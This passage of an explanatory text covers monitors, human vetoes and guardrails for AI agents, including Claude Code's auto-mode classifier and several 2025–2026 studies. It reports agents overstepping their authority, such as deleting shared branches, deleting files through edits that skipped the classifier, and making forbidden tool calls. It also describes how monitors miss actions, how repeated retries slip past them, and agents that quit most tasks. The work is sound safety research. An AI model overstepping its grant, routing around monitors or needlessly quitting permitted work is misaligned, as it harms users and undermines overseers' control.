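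The result may not hold for stronger judges. All the models came from one family, and none had been specially trained to compare futures. For the judges tested, though, trial runs did not help enough to justify the extra steps. Following three proposals for two steps each takes six trial steps for every step the agent keeps, or 300 over a 50-step task.

### Where no copy of the world exists

Cloning a machine copies only what is inside it. Ten clones signed in to the same email account share one mailbox, and a message sent from any of them reaches its recipient. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list email, cloud storage and shopping carts among the shared resources that can keep their runs from being independent. Their OSWorld results exclude eight tasks that needed a Google Drive account, so they provide little evidence about work on outside services.

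A developer can sometimes replace the outside service with an imitation, such as a payment system that records refunds without sending any. The attempts are then safe to discard, but the agent has to repeat the chosen one on the real service, where the balance may have changed or the customer may have canceled the request in the meantime. The judge compared only the simulated attempts, and the live run is a new attempt with no alternatives to choose from.

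This problem is worse for physical robots. After a robot knocks over a pot, someone has to put it back, and the second attempt starts from a slightly different position. If the pot breaks, it can't be used for a second attempt. Several robots can work in parallel on similar pots, but each attempt takes robot time and can cause further damage.

Simulators avoid the damage, but an attempt that succeeds in a simulator may still fail on the real machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which AI agents write programs for robots, reports that researchers rarely measure whether each simulated success carries over. Judging whether an attempt succeeded is also hard. On one benchmark of robots handling objects, the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of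 a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures.

A robot or a payment agent can still generate many proposed actions, but it must choose one without seeing any of them run, and it gets only one attempt.

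## Automated monitors that check each action

If nobody can test an action in a copy of the environment first, a monitor can still stop it before it runs. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. It works like a text filter, but one long task can require hundreds of checks, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

If the monitor wrongly blocks a share f of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through n checked actions without a false alarm is

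(1 − f)^n.

The violence filter that Ziegler and colleagues built for stories rejected about 25% of harmless sentences, and readers noticed no loss of quality. At that rate, an agent would practically never get through 100 checks without a false alarm. The table shows the effect of false alarms on a task with 100 actions. The last two columns give the average number of actions the agent has to propose before it finishes.

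| False alarms per check | Chance of none in 100 checks | Proposals if a false alarm costs one retry | Proposals if a false alarm restarts the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 in 10 trillion | 133 | 12 trillion |
| 8.5% | 0.014% | 109 | 85,000 |
| 0.4% | 67% | Just over 100 | 123 |

For 90% of 100-action tasks to finish without a false alarm, the monitor's false alarm rate has to be about 0.1% per check. For 1,000-action tasks, it has to be about 0.01%.

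In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because some tasks look suspicious throughout and most never do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports, from the company's own records, that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce that share in sessions with about 26 checked actions, though some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct.

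### Claude Code's auto mode

The 8.5% and 0.4% in the table come from the monitor that Gusto uses. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in its auto mode a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, describes three routes an action can take:

- Tools that only read or search run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers can review them later in the project's version history.
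- Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

The classifier works in two stages, like Anthropic's newer chat filters. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same material and reasons about it before giving a verdict. The software blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can also let through an action that the first stage correctly flagged.

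| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overreaching when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server.

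The 17% is a rough estimate based on nine misses out of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The sample therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is worthwhile if each additional missed action does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms. If each false alarm cost ten cents for a retry, those 780 would cost $78, and a developer worried about larger losses from a miss would do better with the first stage alone.

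But a false alarm costs more than ten cents when the agent can't find another way to do the job. Auto mode also stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 8.5% of checks were false alarms, an agent would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

### When a block costs one retry

After a block, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. The agent keeps its files, its earlier results and the conversation so far, so recovering from a false alarm on the ninetieth action takes the tokens for one new proposal. If the block ended the session, the agent would also lose the work from the first 89 actions, unless someone could resume it. Anthropic says that letting the agent continue makes false alarms "survivable".

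OpenAI uses a similar monitor for its own programming agent, Codex, but checks fewer actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where commands can change only certain files and can't reach the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. The monitor reviewed only the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox, and it blocked seven. In four cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user.

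Even if all seven blocks were mistakes, an agent would have a 93% chance of completing 100 actions without being wrongly blocked. Reducing the number of checks therefore helps as much as reducing the error rate. But the monitor cannot catch harm done inside the sandbox, and it missed about 10% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test.

Retrying works only if the next proposal is different enough to pass. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe agents whose models had been trained to refuse suspicious-looking text. When a model refused a harmless step, the software retried, the same words triggered another refusal, and the task ran out of time. The share of tasks that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%. Here the agent's own model refused the step, but a separate monitor could cause the same loop if it blocked actions without giving a useful reason.

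As with redrawn text, each retry gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If an agent keeps proposing versions of the same overreaching action, and the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. Real attempts are less independent, since a monitor that blocks one version will probably block a similar one. Most agents also change course after a block.

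A limit on repeated blocks reduces this risk, but it can end a useful task. Auto mode originally ended an unattended session when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, unattended sessions now continue without the blocked action. A run of false alarms no longer ends the whole task, but a persistent agent can keep trying.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test published in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for an agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they seemed to cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

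For each request, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, covered only that user's jobs for that ticket. The system also held jobs with similar names that belonged to other tickets or other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model judged each against the rules. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

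| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable. Anthropic collected mistakes from its employees' ordinary work, while the test deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones. More than half of the actions in the test were unsafe, which would be very unusual in normal use. Still, the results show that a monitor's miss rate depends heavily on the work it checks. A company whose staff give vague instructions about similarly named jobs shouldn't assume a miss rate of 17%.

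Unchecked file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often opened the project's list of those files and removed entries from it. This was an ordinary edit inside the project folder, so the classifier didn't check it. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the monitor.

In the test, the list stood in for the storage system, so removing an entry counted as deleting the file. In many real projects, editing such a list wouldn't delete any files, and a programmer could restore the old version. Claude Code still lets most edits in the working folder skip the classifier, but not edits to certain protected files. This gap matters most where project files control live systems, because an edit can take effect before anyone reviews it.

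Even without the file edits, the classifier missed 70% of unsafe actions, and a stricter threshold would not have fixed this. In the riskier environments, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier blocked more actions there without becoming much better at distinguishing permitted actions from forbidden ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to 32.8%, from 29.7% when the same agent ran without a monitor.

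### Harm that depends on permission

False alarms accumulate, so a threshold that suits text would halt an agent. Li and Zhao give a different reason why safety methods transfer badly from text to action. They argue that harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a classifier can learn to recognize it, but that the harm in an action depends on whether the user permitted it. The same command to delete user 7731 could be routine maintenance or a serious breach.

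They write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses and A for the authority the user has granted. The action stays within bounds when

auth(a) ⊆ A,

meaning that it uses nothing outside the grant. An agent that needs one folder but opens the whole account violates this condition, even if it completes the task and damages nothing. Li and Zhao argue that A is missing from the text the model reads, so training can teach a model only to react to suspicious wording. In one of their examples, a model trained to resist malicious instructions carried out disguised account deletions in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused.

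A classifier that has learned to spot suspicious wording will probably also block harmless actions. *Parallax* (2026) gives a small example. With every check switched on, its system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in text caused 14 of these false alarms, on actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. When the system instead sent those kinds of actions to a model that considered their context, the system blocked none of the 50.

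Cartagena and Teixeira (*Mind the GAP*, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid carrying them out. They gave six models tools for handling sensitive records and tried to trick them into misusing the tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their written answer. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorized.

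The test scored only the final written answer, so some models may have opened the records and then declined to reveal them. A refusal at that stage still protects the reader of a chat from harmful text, but it can't undo a tool call. Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models didn't attempt fewer of these calls, so a developer can't remove the monitor after it has blocked a few.

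Auto mode's misses offer a test of the authority argument. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, as Li and Zhao would predict. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier could take this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

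The stronger claim, that the text doesn't contain the grant of permission, fits auto mode less well. The classifier reads the user's messages along with the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tried a version that read only the tool calls, and it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. So the messages contain a good deal of information about permission, although they leave many cases open. The classifier also doesn't read the results of tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions there, so it may be unable to tell whether a job belongs to the user.

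Li and Zhao would have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide whether to allow each action by comparing it with an explicit list of what the user has permitted. Security engineers call this principle least privilege. The comparison is reliable once someone has written the list, but a user who asks an agent to clean up old branches rarely names them, so a person or a model still has to interpret the request. Li and Zhao acknowledge that specifying authority for open-ended tasks is unsolved.

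Anthropic's current rules partly follow this approach. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers one action. Rules like these turn some misses into false alarms, which is worthwhile when a block leads only to a retry or a question. The classifier also applies limits that users state in conversation, but the software can drop those limits when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

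Under the authority argument, an unauthorized action that the monitor lets through counts as a miss even if it does no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that two runs can end with the same harmless result even though only one stayed within the user's permission. A developer who counts only damage would score both as successes.

### Effects that the command doesn't show

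A monitor can interpret the user's permission correctly and still fail to predict what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so it removes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another.

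The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They tested the same model as a monitor with three kinds of information:

| What the monitor read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
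| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

To observe each command's effects, the software saved a copy of an isolated container's state and then ran the command there. It kept the result if the monitor approved and restored the saved state if not. The monitor had the same information about the user's permission in all three versions, so the drop in false alarms came from seeing what the command did. Missing information about permission therefore can't fully explain why text checks fail on actions.

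The better evidence helped only when the monitor was capable enough to use it. With a weaker model as the monitor, showing it observed effects reduced the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, using models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and in 6.9% when they replaced the classifier with their own monitor. The 62.7% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product, but it shows that a monitor can do little about harm hidden in code it never reads.

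Anthropic has since given its classifier information about whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these changes helped cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks. In a separate trial, auto mode caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid human testers caught 13.6%.

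### Checking before or after

Checking actions before they run delays all of them, including the good ones. Wu and colleagues' monitor typically took 3.2 seconds per check, which adds more than five minutes to a task with 100 commands. Reviewing actions afterward avoids the wait, but the agent can do more harm in the meantime.

Suppose an agent starts sending mistaken refunds of $50, one at each step. A monitor that stops the first refund prevents the whole loss. If the alarm comes after three refunds, the agent has sent out $150, and after 100 refunds it has sent out $5,000. Some of that money may be recoverable. If the agent instead publishes a password, nearly all the harm may happen at that step, so an alarm one step later may help little more than one the next day.

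*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) measures when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do. It uses 108 recorded runs in which a programming agent went wrong at a known step, and 108 matching runs in which it didn't. An alarm counts as timely if it comes at the first bad step or within the next three.

| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Timely alarms, as a share of flagged bad runs | Clean runs flagged |
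|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 77.8% |
| A language model | 95.4% | 89% | 5.6% |

An alarm at a random step would have been timely 24% of the time, so the text patterns did no better than chance. On average, their first alarm came five steps before anything had gone wrong. The monitor got credit for detecting most of the bad runs largely because its false alarms happened to occur in them.

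The language model's 5.6% false-alarm rate would be higher on longer tasks. The runs in the dataset averaged about 13 steps, so 5.6% per run is roughly 0.45% per step. At that rate, more than a third of clean 100-step runs would include a false alarm.

The test's definition of a timely alarm is lenient for irreversible actions, because it counts an alarm three steps after the first bad step the same as one at that step. The monitors read each action before it ran, so an alarm at the first bad step could prevent all the harm, while one three steps later would let three bad steps through. The language model's median delay was zero steps, which is more reassuring than the 89%. But the runs were written by language models and are tidier than real records, so the first bad step might be harder to identify in practice.

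Wu and colleagues compared their monitor with YoloFS, a system that lets a command run and then shows the agent a summary of the files that changed. The agent can undo the changes if they look wrong. Of the tasks with hidden harm, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% when a separate monitor judged the effects before the software kept them.

Undoing changes usually worked when the agent tried it. Of the 66 runs in which it undid something, only three ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. The main problem was that the agent often failed to act on what it saw. YoloFS relies on the agent to judge its own work, while the other system uses a separate monitor, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from timing alone.

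In a second set of tasks, which included leaks that no command could undo, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no safeguard. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Auto mode combines both kinds of check. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment, then each of the second agent's actions, and finally the completed work. If the final review finds a problem, the software delivers the second agent's report with a security warning, because the actions it describes have already happened.

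## Human vetoes, refusals and stops

An automated monitor can refer an action to a person when its assessment is uncertain. The person's veto prevents harm only if they notice the dangerous request among the ordinary ones and judge it correctly, and if refusing it leaves things in a safe state. The last condition always holds for a rejected paragraph, because nothing outside the system has changed, but it may not hold for a rejected action.

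### Noticing one dangerous command

The study in which auto mode outperformed people, which Anthropic published in August 2026, was a test of noticing. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. During each session, a coding agent repeatedly asked for permission to run commands, and at one point the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands and auto mode caught 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

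| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's detection rate stayed the same.

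Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because a model graded the harm and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

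### Asking about fewer actions

If reviewers become less attentive with each request, asking them more often can make them less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that a guard that refers 500 actions a day to the reviewer can do worse than one that refers five. Its results come from modeling, not tests on people, but the fatigue figures from Anthropic's study allow a rough check.

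Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, and one of them is dangerous. A human reviewer catches a dangerous action 17% of the time in the first 50 approval requests and 5% of the time after that. If the agent requests approval for every action, the reviewer has a 6.2% chance of catching the dangerous one (0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 5%). If a monitor instead sends the reviewer only the five most suspicious actions, the chance is 17% when the dangerous one is among them. The short list is better if it includes the dangerous action more than about 36% of the time.

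Even with a perfect short list, reviewers would still miss 83% of dangerous actions unless they read rare requests more closely than frequent ones. It seems likely that they would, but Anthropic's study didn't test this.

Being careful in general, or knowing about the risks, may not help much either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. Many developers therefore check code, which they can still discard after reading it, more carefully than actions, which can take effect immediately on approval.

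Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. These findings are based on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

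### Judging what a command will do

Some requests are hard to judge even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the user did see a request, but it showed only the command and not what the command would do to their files. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

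Automated monitors have the same problem, and the one given each command's actual effects raised far fewer false alarms. Seeing the effects might help people in the same way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check.

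The reviewer usually has another job to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging the safety of each step and predicting its consequences. A veto works best when the person keeps watching, which conflicts with the agent's purpose of freeing them to do something else.

### Vetoing a plan or a step

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

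Neither figure measures how well people detect danger. Most individual commands are harmless, so a 3% rejection rate might be too high. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. But a 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them.

Plans also contain what people seem best able to judge. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky command. A reviewer can spot the more common problems in a plan before the agent has done anything, when rejecting the plan wastes only the tokens spent writing it. Reviewing one plan can also replace dozens of separate requests, which is less tiring.

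People can read a plan and still misjudge it, though. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Depending on their group, participants could edit the assistant's plan, intervene while it carried out the plan, do both, or do neither. The plans for three of the tasks contained flaws. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawed ones and about the same share of the good ones.

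Editing raised the average quality of one flawed plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but it lowered the scores of all three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Some mistakes appear only after the plan is approved. In one task, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually picked a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could intervene at that point got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for the others. The assistant was much weaker than current agents, so the rates are out of date, but an agent can still make mistakes when carrying out a correct plan.

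In the tablet refund, for example, the plan to "check the order and refund the customer" is reasonable, and the error appears only when the agent enters the Mastercard as the destination. A shop could have a person approve the plan, then approve the refund just before the money moves, after seeing both the original payment method and the proposed one. The reviewer would be asked twice, when a veto is most useful, instead of at every database lookup.

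The reviewer could also correct the destination without rejecting the refund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are adding such options. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return control to a person, who changes the details of an action before it runs. Correcting an action preserves more work than rejecting it, so a reviewer has less reason to let a doubtful one through. The report also warns that attackers may exhaust reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries, so a short, readable plan is useful only if it describes what the agent will do.

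### When saying no leaves a mess

An agent that stops halfway through a task may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database. It copies one batch at a time and deletes those records from the old database before starting the next. If a person stops it after 6,000 records, the shop's software can't find 6,000 customers in the old database or 4,000 in the new one.

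The discard cost of a veto therefore changes during the task. Suppose a monitor estimates a 10% chance that continuing will do $10,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $1,000. Before the agent starts, stopping it wastes perhaps a dollar of tokens, so the veto is worthwhile. Halfway through, stopping might lose the shop $2,000 because it can't take orders, so continuing would be better than simply stopping. Moving the 6,000 records back might be better than either, but someone must have prepared a way to do that.

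The order of the steps also matters. If the agent copies all the records and checks the copy before deleting anything, a person can stop it at any point before the deletion and the old database will still be complete.

If an agent steering a moving car refuses to choose a direction, the car keeps moving, and even braking can cause a collision in traffic. In such cases, a guardrail needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks.

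### Replacing a refusal with a recovery

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a guardrail that learns both when to intervene and what to do instead. They borrowed the idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. Their method starts with a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total, which is negative when the cart is over budget.

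The value of the current situation z is

V(z) = max over strategies of (min over future times t of ℓ(s_t)).

V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The guardrail estimates the same quantity for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the guardrail lets the action go ahead. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest estimate.

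One of their shopping tests shows why looking ahead matters. The cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Without the guardrail, a small language model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, so a check on that step alone would have approved it. But the third removal made failure unavoidable, because the agent could then remove only two of the four remaining items, and removing the two most expensive would still leave a total of $50.99. The agent finished with a cart worth $118.98. With the guardrail, the final total was $40.94.

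The guardrail kept the cart within budget in seven of eight tests, while the unprotected model did so in five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also managed seven without special training. The experiment assumes that checkout goes ahead whatever is in the cart. On a real shopping site, an agent that was over budget could stop safely by not buying anything.

The driving test has no such escape. A simulated car moves at a constant speed, and the agent can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The table compares guardrails by how often the car reached its goal or failed, by hitting an obstacle or leaving the road:

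| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on long-term outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Trained with direct access to the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |

The researchers then used their guardrail to protect other models, where it intervened only when it predicted failure. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, that could detect a dangerous action but respond only by stopping. The classifier had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the car could crash. Pandya and colleagues call this cheating, since a real car would still be moving. The car reached its goal no more often with the classifier than with no guardrail.

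Adding a recovery action to the classifier didn't help much either. The classifier had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, so by the time it raised an alarm, the car often had no way to avoid crashing. A veto has to come while a safe alternative still exists, which may be several steps before the visible mistake.

Their own guardrail was too optimistic. It classified only 56% of the actions it could not recover from as dangerous. Training it also requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. This is feasible for a car on a simple course, but nobody has one that can predict how customers will respond to a mistaken email.

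In a final test, the guardrail could only give advice, and a language model playing the driver decided whether to follow it. The driver reached the goal 64.2% of the time with advice and 44.9% without. A driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice reached it 41.6% of the time with advice and 26.4% without. The guardrail's instructions already included the correct direction, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

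### Agents that stop themselves

An agent that recognizes a risk could stop without waiting for a person to notice. But agents often take risks they can describe. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important.

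When the researchers described each case in general terms, every model recognized more than 98% of the risks. When given the detailed record of an agent's actions, the models recognized 60–88%. When the models had to continue the task themselves from just before the risky step, they acted completely safely in only 5–26% of cases.

The recognition tests contained only risky cases, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The researchers also chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so the low scores don't show how often agents take risks in ordinary work. Still, the same models did much better when asked to check actions before carrying them out. For the eight models in this comparison, the average share of completely safe runs rose from 14% to 45% with written safety guidelines, and to 69% when a second copy of the model criticized each proposed action and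 the agent tried again.

Giving agents explicit permission to quit has a similar effect. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions. Each model worked under three conditions: without an option to quit, with permission to quit, and with instructions to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

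In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without an option to quit, the agent sends the money to the first one. With permission to quit, it recognizes the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. With detailed instructions, it stops and asks which address to use. If the balance is $10,000 and each address is equally likely to be right, the expected loss from guessing is $5,000, while answering the agent's question takes the user a minute. The agent has only read a note by that point, so quitting leaves nothing to undo.

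On a safety scale from 0 to 3, detailed instructions raised the average score by 0.39, while permission alone raised it by 0.17. The average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03 with detailed instructions. Individual models varied widely:

| Model | Safety, no quitting | Safety, detailed instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | −0.01 | 72% |
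| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.42 | +0.09 | 8% |

The small loss of helpfulness could have come with a larger drop in completed tasks, because the scoring rules allowed an agent that quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification to earn 2 out of 3 for helpfulness and full marks for safety. Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three-quarters of its tasks with hardly any effect on its helpfulness score. A user might prefer answering a question to losing a Bitcoin balance, but the work couldn't continue until they answered.

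The experiment also couldn't show how often the agents would quit ordinary work, because every task was designed to be risky. An agent with a 1% chance of wrongly quitting at each step would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a crude response and suggest that agents learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

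### The legal duty to allow a veto

The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to support human vetoes. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Most programming agents would fall outside this category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

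- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

Disregarding an output is enough when the system only recommends an action, such as rejecting a job applicant. If it has already sent the rejection, someone has to reverse the decision, and the applicant may have taken another job by then. The wording about a safe state also means cutting the power may not be enough. For the database transfer, a suitable stop procedure might finish the current batch and then restore the old database.

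The article requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It sets no minimum share of errors that a person must catch. A system could have a stop button that works well and a reviewer who misses most of the cases where it should be pressed. Regulators would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Two inattentive reviewers may still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, as in the coding study, together they would catch 25%. At the 5% rate found late in sessions, they would catch about 10%. Checking a face differs from reading commands, so the real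 rates could be much higher.

These requirements aren't yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment available on EUR-Lex, its legal database. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

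## Making agents' actions cheaper to discard

Under the AI Act, a stop procedure has to leave a system in a safe state, but a stop button only prevents further actions. If an agent has already changed something, the developer needs a way to reverse the change, and usually has to prepare it before the agent starts. Sandboxes and previews keep a change from taking effect, and a delay gives people time to cancel it. Once a change has taken effect, the developer has to rely on snapshots, undo commands or compensation.

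### Isolation in a sandbox

In a sandbox, an agent can edit files and run programs without affecting anything outside. If the work turns out badly, the developer only has to delete the sandbox. The tokens and time spent on the run are still lost, along with any good work it produced. Cloned virtual machines, which let a judge compare several attempts, rely on the same isolation.

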